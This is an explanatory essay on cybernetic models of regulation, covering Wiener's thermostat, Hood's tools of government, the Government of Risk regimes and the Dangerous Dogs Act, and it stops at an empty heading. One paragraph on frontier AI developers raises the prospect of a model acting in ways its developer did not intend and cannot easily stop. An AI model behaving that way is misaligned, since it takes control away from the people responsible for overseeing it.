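# Cybernetic models of regulatory regimes: detectors, effectors and standard-setting

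## Regulation described as a control system

A control system, such as a house thermostat, keeps something within preferred limits by comparing its state with a goal and acting on the difference. Two British scholars of public administration, Andrew Dunsire (1924–2015) and Christopher Hood (1947–2025), brought the idea into the study of government, and research that builds on their work treats regulation as a control system. To keep drinking water clean, for example, someone has to decide how clean it should be, someone has to find out how clean it is, and someone has to act on the water companies when the two do not match. Writers on regulation call this approach cybernetic, after cybernetics, the general study of control in machines, living things and organisations.

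The approach divides regulation into three components. *Standard-setting* fixes the goal, rule or limit. *Information-gathering* finds out what people and firms are doing, using instruments called *detectors*. *Behaviour-modification* changes what they do, using instruments called *effectors*. The scheme is mainly used to diagnose which component is limiting the others. This helps a government that is unhappy with its control over some risk decide whether to rewrite the rules, gather more information or enforce the existing rules more strongly, since it can rarely do all three at once.

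### A thermostat and a factory

Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that gave the field its name, used the household thermostat as an example of feedback with no human in the chain. If someone sets the dial to 20 °C and the thermometer reads 17 °C, for example, the thermostat compares the two figures and switches on the boiler. As the room warms, the thermometer registers the change. This makes the process a loop, because the result of each action becomes information that governs the next. The boiler stops when the room reaches 20 °C and starts again when the room cools. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action always opposes the departure from the goal.

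A thermostat corrects a room's temperature without any information about why it changed. It registers an open window, a frost or guests leaving a party only as a gap between the room's temperature and the one set on the dial. A boiler on a timer has an effector but no detector, so it burns for the same two hours on a mild evening as on a freezing one, and the room's temperature varies with the weather. A thermostat without a boiler would detect the cold but could not correct it, and one without a dial would have nothing to compare its reading with.

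Wiener also gave an example with a person in the loop. A railway signalman pulls levers that move signals and switches down the line, but he cannot assume that they have moved, because the switches may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm. Each signal and switch therefore has a telltale in the signal tower that shows its actual position, and the signalman works from the telltales, whatever orders he has given. Anyone who governs by issuing rules likewise needs a detector to find out whether people have complied.

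More force does not always mean more control, either. A badly designed thermostat, as Wiener notes, can send the temperature of a house into violent swings. One of the cases he works through is a system whose only defect is lateness: every response arrives after a fixed delay *T*. Suppose that the loop answers each deviation *d* from the steady level with a push in the opposite direction, λ times as large. Then

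*d*(*t*) = −λ · *d*(*t* − *T*)

With λ at 0.5, a deviation of 4 degrees becomes −2, then 1, then −0.5, and dies away. With λ at 1.5, it becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5, and it keeps growing for any λ above 1. A regulator who learns of a problem late and then reacts very strongly is in something like the second case, though nobody could measure λ for a real agency.

A hypothetical factory discharges waste water into a river. Its permit limits suspended solids to 30 milligrams per litre. Every week a technician takes a sample at the outfall and a laboratory measures it. One week the result is 45. An inspector compares this with the permit limit and sends the firm a notice to correct the breach within fourteen days or pay a fine. The firm replaces a worn filter. The next sample measures 24, and the inspector closes the file.

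| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| What the system controls | Temperature of the room | Solids in the waste water |
| Standard-setting | Dial at 20 °C | Permit limit of 30 mg per litre |
| Information-gathering | Thermometer | Weekly sample and laboratory test |
| Comparison | 17 against 20 | 45 against 30 |
| Behaviour-modification | Boiler | Notice, with a fine behind it |
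| Feedback | Next reading | Next sample |

The general definition of a control system covers both columns of the table. Colin Scott, in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, takes it from *The Government of Risk* (2001), by Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin. Any control system has a standard, goal or set of values; monitoring or feedback, which compares what is happening with that standard; and some action that tries to bring the two into line. Scott adds that in classical regulation these are typically a legal rule, monitoring by an agency, a government department or a self-regulatory body, and sanctions for breach. Comparison has its own row in the table, but Scott includes it in monitoring.

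In the definition, the action aligns the controlled variables with the goal "as they are perceived by the monitoring component". The system therefore controls the measurement, and it controls the world only as far as the measurement is a good one. A thermostat next to a radiator will hold its own reading at 20 degrees while the far end of the room stays cold. Similarly, if the factory has a second pipe that nobody samples, the weekly results can satisfy the permit for years while the river gets dirtier.

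The comparison with a machine is also weak because factory managers, unlike a boiler, have interests. They can dispute the laboratory's result, schedule the dirtiest work between samples, or calculate that paying the fine is cheaper than installing the filter.

Real agencies seldom do nearly everything, as the single agency in the invented case could. Scott considers the United States rather exceptional in how often it gives all three functions to one regulatory agency. In most rich democracies, legislatures make the rules, a mixture of departments, specialist agencies and private bodies monitors compliance, and only courts can impose formal sanctions, once a monitoring body or third party brings a case. The literature therefore uses the *regulatory regime* as its unit of analysis, meaning all the bodies, rules and practices that together control one risk or activity, whether or not one agency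 runs them. Splitting the functions has a drawback. In *Regulating the Public Sector*, a later tribute to Hood, Scott points out that legislatures, agencies and courts are unlikely to reason alike about what a regime is for.

### What counts as regulation

"Regulation" has no settled meaning. Economists tend to use the word for government intervention in markets, some lawyers for a type of legal rule, and some sociologists for almost anything that shapes conduct. Many writers have borrowed the definition of the American sociologist Philip Selznick, who in 1985 described regulation as "sustained and focused control" by a public agency over activities that a community values. The word "sustained" excludes one-off interventions.

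Julia Black (2002), in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, considered the cybernetic definition while looking for one that did not tie regulation to the state. In Hood's version, control is the ability to keep a system within some preferred subset of its possible states (the number of possible states is the system's variety). Control requires all three of the capacities to set standards, gather information and modify behaviour. Black saw the appeal of this definition, since most people associate regulation with rules, monitoring and enforcement. But social norms and culture can do all three without anyone intending it, so the definition would include every form of social control. It also makes success part of the definition, so an investigator would have to establish that an arrangement works before calling it regulation.

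Black's solution was to define regulation as an attempt at control rather than as control itself. She describes it as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" that follows defined standards or purposes, aims at a broadly identified outcome, and may involve "mechanisms of standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour-modification". This definition excludes markets and customs, because nobody is attempting to alter behaviour through them. It still includes a regime whose inspectors never carry out inspections, but classes it as ineffective regulation.

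Black's definition does not require every component of a regime to work. A definition that did would be no help in finding a regime's weakest component, because it would exclude the regimes most worth examining. Black also kept the three components in her wording because, without them, scholars tend to study the rules and forget the rest. Her definition and the cybernetic one are more useful together than as alternatives, since hers identifies what to examine and the control model lists what to check.

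Much of the control inside organisations fits this description but is not regulation in the ordinary sense. The factory's owner, for example, sets standards for the plant manager, asks for figures and acts on them. Hood and Scott (2000) distinguished regulation from management in *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age*, a study of the auditors, inspectors and other bodies that oversee government. Their first condition, which every control system meets, is that one organisation is trying to shape the behaviour of another. The second is an arm's-length relationship, in which the overseer cannot issue "orders of the day", move the other organisation's resources around at will or pick out its senior staff for dismissal. It has to work through general rules or standards, make some attempt to monitor what happens, and try to correct departures from the rules. Finally, the overseer needs a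 formal mandate, which distinguishes it from a lobby group. The mandate can come from a statute, a treaty or at least an executive act of government.

These conditions carry over easily to firms. A factory's owner can order a new filter and sack a manager who objects, but the inspector can do neither. An angling club that tests the river every weekend may have better data than the inspector, but it has no official authority to make the firm respond. Black would be readier than Hood and Scott to count private bodies as regulators, because her definition does not require a mandate. This disagreement makes no difference where a government agency is applying a statute.

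Regulators work at arm's length, which matters a good deal for the control model. Unlike a thermostat, which acts directly on the boiler, a regulator acts on people who then decide what to do about their own machinery. It often relies on the same people for its information.

### How the idea reached the study of government

Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman. Peter Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, dates the coinage to the summer of 1947 and notes that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used the same root to form a French word for the science of government. Wiener did not know this at the time. He came to the subject through a wartime project on aiming anti-aircraft guns, with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Their device never worked very well, but they concluded from the attempt that the gun had to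 correct itself continuously as the aircraft moved and the barrel turned, and that purposeful behaviour in general might depend on feedback loops of this kind.

In Britain, Stafford Beer carried the idea over to the management of organisations. Scott's tribute places Dunsire and Hood directly after him, as the people who applied cybernetics to public management. Dunsire taught politics at the University of York, and Hood was an undergraduate there until 1968. In All Souls College's *Christopher Hood* (2025), the text of a memorial event, the political scientist Martin Lodge dates Hood's interest in control to those undergraduate years. He credits Dunsire's engineering background for the scheme that Hood used from then on, in which a control system consists of directors, detectors and effectors. ("Director" is Hood's earlier name for the standard-setting component.)

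Edward Page and Iain McLean (2025), in their British Academy memoir *Christopher Hood*, give a similar account of Hood's debt to Dunsire. Dunsire mainly studied how anyone keeps control over an administration. His cybernetic approach differed from the sociological approaches of the time and from later principal-agent theories, which start from the conflicting interests of those who delegate a task and those who carry it out. Page and McLean see Dunsire's influence both in the subjects Hood chose and in how he studied them.

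Hood's first book, *The Limits of Administration* (1976), begins with an imaginary state of "perfect administration", in which a policy goes exactly as its makers intended. This would require clear objectives, unambiguous and complete instructions, and an organisation with a wide span of control. Information would flow through the organisation perfectly, everyone would comply with instructions from above, and there would be enough time and money. No administration meets all these conditions, and Hood used them to diagnose failures, naming the kinds that follow when one of the conditions does not hold. For example, "multi-organisational suboptimization" occurs when too many bodies are involved in the same task.

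Several of the conditions are parts of a control loop. Clear objectives correspond to a dial that has been set, perfect information to a thermometer that is never wrong, and perfect compliance to a boiler that always lights. The book also rightly includes time and money, which have no place in the simple thermostat. In a review quoted by Page and McLean, George Jones, later a colleague of Hood's at the London School of Economics, wrote that such a list would not let administrators predict the winner, but it would "help them make more intelligent bets".

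Hood's later books made the control loop more explicit. *The Tools of Government* (1983) sorted the instruments of government into detectors and effectors, and *The Government of Risk* applied the three components to nine British regimes. According to Scott, the two books now provide a standard framework for judging whether a regulatory system is viable. Scholars of regulation had long noticed that governments tend to announce new standards without providing adequate means of enforcing them. Under the control model, this fails because a regime also needs a way to detect departures from the standard and a way to correct them.

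### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments regulate these companies largely because some of the possible harm would fall on people who never chose to use their products. A model might help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or it might act in ways its developer did not intend and cannot easily stop. The developers also know far more about their models than any official does, and competition gives each of them a reason to release a new model before they have finished testing it.

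## Hood's tools of government as detectors and effectors

A government that wants to control an AI developer, a taxpayer or a cattle farmer has to use means it already has. In *Tools of Government*, Hood (1983) tried to list those means for governments in general. In *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age*, Hood and Margetts (2007) revised the list after the internet arrived.

*ابزارهاي دولت در عصر ديجيتال* (Abdolhosseinzadeh, 2020), a Persian review of the revised book, explains that what a government does could be described by how it reaches decisions or by the matters it deals with, such as jobs, security and health, though a list of such matters soon grows long and miscellaneous. Hood and Margetts instead describe the tools that a government uses on the world outside it. They sort these tools into detectors and effectors, as the 1983 book did. They also identify four basic resources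 that a government needs to use them: nodality, authority, treasure and organisation, whose initials give the *NATO scheme* its name.

### The four resources and their limits

Depaoli, Sorrentino and De Marco, in *Social and ethical shifts in the digital age*, quote a definition of *nodality* as "the property of being in the middle of a social network". Because so many people deal with a government, it learns a great deal without trying and can reach a large audience with its announcements. It need not be the only centre of information. But its messages have an effect only if people notice and believe them, and a ministry that has wrongly denied one outbreak of disease will persuade fewer people next time.

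*Authority* is the power to demand, forbid, guarantee and adjudicate, as Margetts (2015) put it in the talk *Citizens, Governments and Information in a Changing Digital World*. It extends only as far as a government's legal standing. A tax inspector can demand a firm's accounts if a statute gives inspectors that power, but otherwise can only ask for them. Abdolhosseinzadeh adds that authority is also limited because official instructions tend to be inflexible.

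*Treasure* means money and anything else a government can freely exchange, such as credit. It is useful only where somebody is willing to sell what the government wants, and it runs out.

*Organisation* is a stock of people, land, buildings and equipment, arranged so that a government can do something itself instead of ordering or paying someone else to do it. Capacity limits its use, since a hundred inspectors can visit only so many farms in a week.

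The resources also act on different things. Nodality acts on what people know and think, authority on their rights and duties, and treasure on their bank balances. Organisation acts on their physical surroundings or, when the police arrest someone, on their bodies.

### Eight kinds of tool

A government can use each of the four resources as a detector and as an effector, so there are eight kinds of tool. The table below gives a tax-collection example for each, with the name of each kind in italics.

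| Resource | Detector | Effector |
|---|---|---|
| Nodality | *Nodal receivers*: a neighbour's unprompted tip about undeclared income | *Messages*: a letter reminding people of the filing deadline |
| Authority | *Requisitions*: a tax return that the law obliges people to complete | *Tokens of authority*: a formal assessment that fixes what someone owes |
| Treasure | *Rewards*: a payment to a whistleblower | *Payments*: a discount for paying early |
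| Organisation | *Ergonomic detectors*: scanners and searches at a port | *Direct action*: officers seizing smuggled cigarettes |

Ergonomic detectors are the equipment and trained staff that a government uses to gather information for itself.

Abdolhosseinzadeh reproduces a similar comparison of three agencies. The tax agency has nothing in the cell for payments, as might be expected of a body that collects money, though many local governments give a discount for early payment. An agriculture ministry, by contrast, uses all eight kinds of tool. It advises farmers and receives reports of crop pests. It makes farmers register and notify it of animal diseases, and it can ban them from moving their animals. It pays subsidies and gets information about farms through the subsidy programmes. Its own staff take crop samples, vaccinate animals and slaughter infected ones.

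Effectors differ in how widely a government aims them. An official can telephone one taxpayer, a health ministry can send every doctor guidance on expensive drugs, and a government can run a television campaign for everyone. Payments range similarly from a contract with one named supplier to an open offer whose takers the government does not know in advance. A government can also use its nodality by staying silent, for example by withholding figures on suicide. Abdolhosseinzadeh lists an intermediate case, "privished" messages, which a government publishes in a form so expensive or restricted that few people will see them.

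### Unasked, sought and demanded information

Detectors differ in how much initiative the government takes. With nodality, the government is most passive when it receives information that is a by-product of something else. Electronic ticketing, for example, produces travel records that a transport ministry can use for planning. Ear trumpets, Abdolhosseinzadeh's term for channels such as a free telephone line or a complaints office, come next. The government provides the channel and waits for people to use it. Officials can also read the newspapers or ask people directly. In all these cases people are free not to answer.

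Authority removes that freedom. The mildest requisitions oblige people to display something, such as a number plate, or to notify the government when something happens. Tax returns are more demanding, and inspections, which may come without warning, are more demanding still. The same questionnaire can therefore belong to either resource. It is an ordinary inquiry if people may throw it away, but a requisition if a false answer is an offence, as with many censuses.

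The other two resources have similar ranges. A government can advertise a standing reward and wait for informants, or it can approach a particular person with an offer. It can install a turnstile that everyone sees, or use a mobile or hidden scanner.

These differences affect what a government learns. Tips are almost free, but they come only from people who happen to know something and have a reason to pass it on, and an agency cannot tell how many evaders go unreported. Returns cover everyone, but the people who fill them in have an interest in the answer. If a factory has a secret second pipe, its regulator is more likely to learn of it from a neighbour's call or an unannounced visit than from the factory's returns. Inspections take up staff time, so an agency can make only a limited number. Rewards attract false information as well as true, so officials have to check what they receive.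 Abdolhosseinzadeh notes that governments mostly use rewards when other methods do not work and the information is very important.

A sensible tax agency combines several detectors. It might require a return from each taxpayer and a report of the same income from the employer, then send an inspector where the two differ.

### Choosing among the tools

Hood and Margetts judge a government's choice of tools by whether the government considered the alternatives and whether the tool suits the job, uses bureaucracy sparingly and is morally acceptable.

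Whether a tool suits the job depends partly on the public. For messages, the relevant factors are how many people there are, how far they agree with the government and how much attention they are paying. People pay close attention to a campaign that explains a new currency, but they may ignore a leaflet about recycling if they have already received many.

The resources differ in cost and in how heavily they burden people. A government can repeat a message or an order at little cost, but it cannot reuse money or staff time it has already spent. According to Depaoli and colleagues, a government that wants to intrude as little as possible will prefer nodality and treasure to authority and organisation. Margetts calls nodality the cheapest tool and the one that causes citizens least "trouble, vexation and oppression", a phrase that goes back to Adam Smith's advice on taxes. Authority is cheap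 to use but restrictive, treasure is expensive but intrudes little, and organisation is usually both expensive and intrusive.

That ranking is only a starting point. An order is cheap only while most people obey it, because enforcing it against the rest takes inspectors and courts. The tests can also conflict. Slaughtering an infected herd is costly and harsh, but distributing leaflets will not cure the cattle. In such a case, the best a government can do is reach only the intended targets and hit them "only as hard as they need to be hit", as Hood and Margetts put it (quoted by Depaoli and colleagues).

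### What the 2007 edition changed

The original book covered effectors before detectors. The revision takes each resource in turn, starting each discussion with detection, and gives more space to how governments get information. The new order fits one of the revision's main conclusions, that digital technology had changed detectors more than effectors. By 2007 nearly everyone in rich countries carried a mobile phone, and phone records are a source of information that few officials could have imagined in 1983.

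Hood and Margetts kept the same four resources. They argued that many apparently new instruments were "old instruments in a new technological context", and they wanted categories that did not depend on any technology. A tax return is a requisition whether it arrives by post or online. Because the category stays fixed, one can see that the main changes are in the cost and speed of handling the return. Hood (2007), in *Intellectual obsolescence and intellectual makeovers*, went further and argued that changes in technology make such categories more necessary, because comparisons over time depend on them.

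Effectors improved most in their targeting. Governments could now send different messages, permits and payments to different groups at little extra cost. Even physical barriers became more selective. For example, a gate with a number-plate reader can let only residents through.

Nodality became harder for governments to keep. Margetts points out that they used to have it simply by being governments, but citizens now spend their time in streams of online messages from which government is often absent. ICTlogy (2007), a blog with notes on one of her lectures, describes an experiment in which people looked for answers through an open web search. Only 56 per cent of the answers came from government sources, and the British government's main website supplied a minority. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) applies the idea of nodality to individual politicians and journalists on social media,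 who can now acquire their own. Margetts and John (2024), in *How rediscovering nodality can improve democratic governance in a digital world*, argue that citizens who become more central to information networks can strengthen a government's position as well as challenge it.

Depaoli and colleagues set against the 2007 book a deeper objection from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who denies that digital technology is a neutral means of sharpening older tools. Online systems infer people's preferences from their behaviour and then adjust what those people see, sometimes before they have consciously decided anything. Describing such a system as a better detector and a better effector would be accurate, but it would miss the speed of the loop and its invisibility to the people inside it. Private companies also run most of these systems, and a list of government's tools does not cover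 them. The objection limits what the scheme can describe, but it does not show that the four resources are the wrong ones for government itself.

### Instruments that belong in two cells

Margetts's lecture notes include the phrase "detectors doubling up as effectors", and this happens offline too. Suppose that an education ministry publishes a league table of schools by exam results. It usually gets the results by requiring schools to send them in, which is detection by authority. Publishing the table informs parents, so it is an effector that uses nodality. If parents then avoid the bottom school and funding follows the pupils, publication also punishes the school, which loses money without any order or grant cut from the ministry.

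The scheme can handle this if one classifies each use of an instrument rather than the instrument itself. Collecting the results belongs in one cell and publishing them in another. A later ministry order to close the school would belong in a third.

The distinction may also help explain a puzzle about international rankings of governments. *Recent or Current Publications Available Online*, a page on Hood's website, describes a 2009 talk in which he asked why demand for such rankings was growing when research kept stressing their limits as overall measures. One possible answer is that a ranking can be a powerful effector even if it is a poor detector. A minister who wants to shame a rival or push through a reform needs a ranking that people notice, and its accuracy matters less. But the shame also gives the ranked governments a reason to improve their figures without improving anything else,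 so a ranking can become less accurate as its influence grows.

A taxi licence serves as both a detector and an effector. The application form is a requisition, because drivers must give their name, address and criminal record. The licence is a token of authority, because it permits something that would otherwise be illegal, and the threat of losing it influences how the driver behaves. Renewal updates the information. If the driver must display the licence on the dashboard, passengers know whom to name in a complaint, which helps the city detect bad driving. If a city abolishes the licence to save drivers trouble, it also loses its list of taxi drivers, and it may not notice until it needs to contact them.

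Some tools are hard to classify even by their use. Abdolhosseinzadeh mentions tax exemptions as a form of payment, under treasure, but they also appear under authority in the comparison of agencies. Both classifications make sense, since an exemption leaves a firm with more money and only an official decision can grant it. Such overlaps make it harder to count a government's tools. They matter less to someone asking what a government could find out or change, who can note both resources.

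### Is this more than stamp collecting?

In 1983, Hood asked whether collecting and displaying the tools of government was any more useful than collecting stamps. He thought the scheme probably had limited practical use, beyond helping people make sense of complexity and perhaps getting policymakers to think a little more about what they were doing. Page and McLean find this answer surprisingly modest.

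The worry is fair, because the eight cells do not predict which tool a government will choose or whether it will work. An empty cell does not prove that anything is wrong either, as the tax agency without payments shows. Other scholars have proposed different lists, and the facts do not obviously favour one over another. Lester Salamon's list has fourteen points, and Peter John added institutions and networks to the set.

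Hood later replied that these approaches mostly address different questions. Some scholars treat types of institution as the tools, others study the politics of choosing between tools, and Hood looks for basic categories that hold across institutions and technologies. Why one government taxes sugar and another only labels it, for example, is a question about the politics of choice. His defence is reasonable, but it is also a concession that his scheme explains little by itself.

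Hood was perhaps too modest in one respect. Unlike a stamp album, his scheme suggests where to look when a tool fails, because the limits on the four resources are small causal claims. If a vaccination campaign that relies on messages is failing, people may not believe the ministry, and a larger advertising budget will do little to change that. If inspections are failing, the agency may have all the legal powers it needs but too few inspectors.

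### Are all tools informational now?

Peter John, the political scientist who extended the list, has argued that the four resources are less distinct than they look. In *All tools are informational now* (2022), a chapter first printed in 2014, he distinguishes a tool from its communication. A legislature can publish a law or raise a tax, but people respond only to what they learn about it. Every tool therefore depends on communication, and the wording and timing of the message affect how well the tool works.

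In *nudges and information are means to assist conventional forms of policy implementation*, John draws on psychology to take this further. People do not respond to costs and incentives in a simple way, so small changes, such as a different default option on a form or a well-timed reminder, can affect behaviour more than one might expect. Governments have more chances to design such details as more of their work moves online.

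Critics reply that nudges of this kind are too weak to change entrenched habits such as driving or overeating, and John cites a House of Lords report on behaviour change that supports this view. He answers that the same research can also improve laws, taxes and fines, so nobody has to choose between a nudge and a fine. He also argues that newer, more sophisticated interventions get much stronger results than the early information campaigns, though he gives no figures.

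His argument shows only that most tools need information to work, not that they are all informational. A fine deters nobody if nobody has heard of it, but even a well-written letter about a fine stops working once people discover that the agency has no power to impose it. Some direct action hardly depends on a message, since a locked gate stops a lorry whether or not the driver has read the notice. Nodality seems better described as a resource in its own right that also affects how well a government can use the other three.

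### No place for the standard

Neither book's classification has a category for goals. The 1983 book is divided into parts on effecting tools, detection and the analysis of tools in use. Goals are missing because both books are about the point where government meets the outside world. A control system needs detectors and effectors there, but governments usually decide what they want internally. The 2007 book covers that internal machinery only briefly, by design.

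Hood's classification of tools has no place for standards, as a speed limit shows. The legal order to obey the limit is an effector that uses authority, and a roadside camera is a detector that uses organisation, but the figure of 30 miles an hour is neither. If 30 is too fast for a street outside a school, better cameras and larger fines will only make drivers follow the wrong limit more closely. *The Government of Risk*, in which Hood and his co-authors turned from single tools to whole regimes, made standard-setting a separate component.

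## The three components of a regulatory regime

### From tools to regimes

Hood's tools cover what one government can do, but several bodies usually share control of a risk. One example is radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into buildings and can cause lung cancer. In the 1990s the British government surveyed radon levels area by area, following European advice that member states assess them, and householders decided whether to test their homes. A list of the government's tools would include the survey but leave out the householders.

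Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) compared whole regimes in *Where risk society meets the regulatory state*. They described a regime as a bundle of director, detector and effector activities, some carried out by the state and some by other institutions. They examined the British regimes for radon in homes, dangerous dogs, and pesticides in food and water. Earlier writers had tended either to theorise about entire societies or to argue about the right limit for a single risk. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, for example, held that modern societies increasingly struggle with dangers of their own making. A theory that broad cannot easily explain why one government treats two dangers differently.

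The 1999 paper used market failure as its null hypothesis, the simple explanation that any other must improve on. On this view, the state regulates a risk only to the extent that people cannot deal with it through their own choices and bargains. Hood and his co-authors then asked how much of the variation among their three cases market failure left unexplained.

Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin (2001), in *The Government of Risk*, extended the comparison to nine British regimes and named the components standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour-modification. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* lists the nine risks: attacks by dangerous dogs outside the home, radon at home and at work, benzene (a cancer-causing chemical in car exhaust) in the open air and at work, reoffending by convicted paedophiles, injuries on local roads, and pesticide residues in food and in drinking water.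 Radon, benzene and pesticides are useful for comparison because each appears in two settings. The hazard is the same in both, so something else must explain any difference in how the state handles it.

For each regime, the study distinguished *context*, the setting in which regulators work, from *content*, the regulation itself. Context and content each have three parts, which the table explains using the example of pesticides in drinking water.

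| Part of the grid | What it covers | Pesticides in drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| Context: type of risk | The harm and who is exposed to it | Possible long-term harm to anyone who drinks tap water |
| Context: public attitudes | What people fear and want done | Most people want no pesticide in their water |
| Context: organised interests | Firms, lobbies and professions with a stake | Water companies, pesticide makers, farmers, green groups |
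| Content: size | How much regulation there is | A numerical limit and compulsory monitoring |
| Content: structure | Who does what, and with what resources | A European limit, a national regulator, companies that test their own water |
| Content: style | The attitudes and habits of those involved | Tolerance of breaches in the 1980s, open reporting later |

The investigator considers all six parts for each of the three components, which makes eighteen cells per regime. Filling in the grid is laborious, but it keeps the investigator from labelling a whole regime strict or lax. For example, a regime can have long, detailed rules but almost nobody checking whether people follow them.

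### What the nine regimes showed

Hood and his co-authors found large differences between regimes even within one country. They concluded that broad theories such as Beck's could not fully explain the growth or variety of risk regulation. *The Government of Risk* examines three main forces (market failure, public opinion and organised interests) and adds officials' efforts to avoid blame. These forces affected the components differently, so different parts of the same regime often needed different explanations.

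Market failure can partly explain how the UK regulated radon. The government's radiation advisers estimated that radon caused or aggravated about 2,500 lung cancers a year in the UK, perhaps 250 of them through exposure at work. Homes therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the harm. Yet employers had been subject to binding rules since 1985, while homeowners did not have to test for radon and sellers did not have to tell buyers about it. This makes some sense if the state intervenes only where people cannot protect themselves. Householders can buy a test and act on the result, but an employee cannot easily test or ventilate someone else's building.

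Market failure also gives a reason to regulate dogs, since a pedestrian cannot bargain with the owner of every dog on the street. But it does not explain why Parliament acted in 1991 or why it singled out four types of dog. Public alarm explains both much better.

Organised interests affected two components of the food regime in opposite ways. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein 2001), an article from the same project, found that food and farming companies wanted more openness about how the government set standards but opposed openness about enforcement, citing commercial confidentiality. From 1988 the agriculture ministry systematically tested food for pesticides, but it published only combined results and did not reveal where the samples came from. In 1999 the government decided to name retailers and suppliers. Even then, it reported only once a year and gave suppliers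 at least eight weeks' notice, so a supplier with a bad result could claim to have fixed the problem long ago.

In drinking water, the standard came years before the other two components. A European directive of 1980 limited pesticide residues to 0.1 parts per billion, which was intended to be effectively zero. British officials at first assumed that the water met this limit and saw little need to check. When research in the early 1980s revealed many breaches, the government replied that most were harmless. Ministers told water suppliers that they could exceed the limit if they met other, generally looser, limits based on health. After the government privatised the water industry in England and Wales in 1989, the companies had to monitor residues, disclose the results and propose plans for dealing with them. By 2001 they had spent about £2 billion on compliance.

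The strict limit alone was not enough, since it had existed for almost a decade before the rest of the regime was in place. It is harder to tell which later change made the difference, because monitoring and publication became compulsory at the same time as the state privatised the suppliers, and the new companies could pass the whole cost on to customers who had no other supplier.

Blame avoidance is easiest to see in the benzene regime. Scientists had known for almost thirty years that benzene causes cancer, but until the 1990s Britain collected little or no information on how much of it was in the air. In 1997 the government set an objective of 5 parts per billion, to take effect only in 2004. Officials expected changes in engines and fuel to have achieved most of the reduction by then. Local authorities became responsible for assessing air quality, and one that missed the target could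 defend itself by pointing to its action plan. The standard required little that was not going to happen anyway, which Hood and Rothstein call "inertia compliance".

The project studied nine cases from one country and considered at least four possible forces, so its evidence that no single theory fits everything is stronger than its evidence about which force produced which component. Regulatory Frontlines, a blog on regulatory research, recommends the grid as a starting point for evaluating regimes, but notes that the book is not meant as a blueprint for a good one.

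### The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991

In *Dangerous Dogs*, Weir (2024) counts eleven serious dog attacks in Britain in the year before the Act, seven of them involving young children. The Home Secretary promised "to rid the country of the menace of these fighting dogs", and the government introduced a bill within four days of the latest attack (Bleasdale-Hill and Dickinson, 2016, *Dangerous dogs*). Until then, the main law was an 1871 Act that let police seize dangerous strays and civil courts order owners to control or destroy their dogs.

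The new standards were severe. One made it a crime to let any dog be dangerously out of control in a public place. A dog met that definition if someone had reasonable grounds to fear injury, whether or not it hurt anyone. Another restricted pit bull terriers, Japanese tosas and any other type that a minister designated as bred for fighting. Nobody could breed, sell or give away such a dog, or take it out in public without a muzzle and a lead. Offenders faced a fine, up to six months in prison, or both. The government wanted these types to die out in England and Wales.

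Information-gathering was much weaker. As Hood and Rothstein described the regime in 2001, owners in Great Britain had no duty to register a dog or fit it with identification unless it belonged to one of the four listed types. Nobody had to report a dog attack, and the authorities had no duty to collect figures on attacks, so ministers had no official database for checking whether the risk from dogs was falling. Northern Ireland had both a register and statistics. For road safety, drivers had to report accidents and the government published national figures, which ministers could use to check whether the roads were becoming safer.

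Finding the banned dogs was also difficult. The Act refers to types rather than breeds, so a crossbreed with the right physical features counts as a pit bull. The Act makes the owner prove that a dog is not of a banned type. This spares prosecutors a hard argument about the dog's ancestry, but it helps only after the police have noticed the dog. Courts could let owners keep harmless dogs of a banned type if they entered them on an official index and took out insurance. Such an index lists owners the authorities already know about, who are probably not the ones they most need to find.

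Behaviour-modification was weaker than the heavy penalties suggested. At first courts had to order a dog's destruction in some circumstances, but the offence of having a dog out of control applied mainly to public places, and judges had to decide whether a shared driveway counted as one. Police chiefs told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that ten extremely serious attacks had taken place on private property in seven years, and that the owners in such cases were effectively immune from prosecution. Bleasdale-Hill and Dickinson also point out that owners range from conscientious people to members of gangs who organise dog fights, and that some are unlikely to respond to a change in the law alone.

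Because the state did not count attacks, researchers had to look elsewhere for evidence of the Act's effect. The National Canine Research Council, an American body that opposes breed bans, lists a study by Klaassen, Buckley and Esmail that compared bites treated in an accident and emergency department before the Act and two years after it. An American Bar Association newsletter reports that they found no significant effect on dog attacks. One hospital's records could easily miss a modest improvement, so the study does not rule out a small effect, but it does make a large one less likely.

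The standard may have targeted the wrong dogs. The same newsletter cites a study from Aragon in Spain, where the supposedly dangerous breeds accounted for 2.4 per cent of reported bites before a similar law and 3.5 per cent afterwards. If British figures were similar, even perfect enforcement of the ban would not have prevented most bites, though the listed dogs might still cause a larger share of the worst injuries. Baldwin, Hutter and Rothstein point out in *Risk Regulation, Management and Compliance*, a report to a public inquiry into a hospital, that full compliance may disappoint policymakers because a rule can cover too much or too little. The dog ban probably did both, since it covered gentle pit bulls and missed aggressive dogs of other breeds.

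Lawyers have been just as critical. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025), by the British animal-law group ALAW, reports that critics have found the Act unworkable in practice from the start and that the High Court agreed in one case. Parliament has made two important amendments to the Act. In 1997 it gave courts more discretion over whether to destroy dogs, and in 2014 it extended the general offence to private property, except for attacks on trespassers in a home. The 2014 amendment closed a gap in the regime's behaviour-modification component.

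In September 2023 the Prime Minister announced that he would ban the American Bully XL, and its addition to the list took effect on 31 December. Weir notes that the government had proposed no other reform of the Act. A minister can extend the list by order, which took less than four months in this case. A reliable national count of attacks would have required new duties for police forces, councils or hospitals, and would not have reassured the public that winter.

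### Why different bodies hold the components

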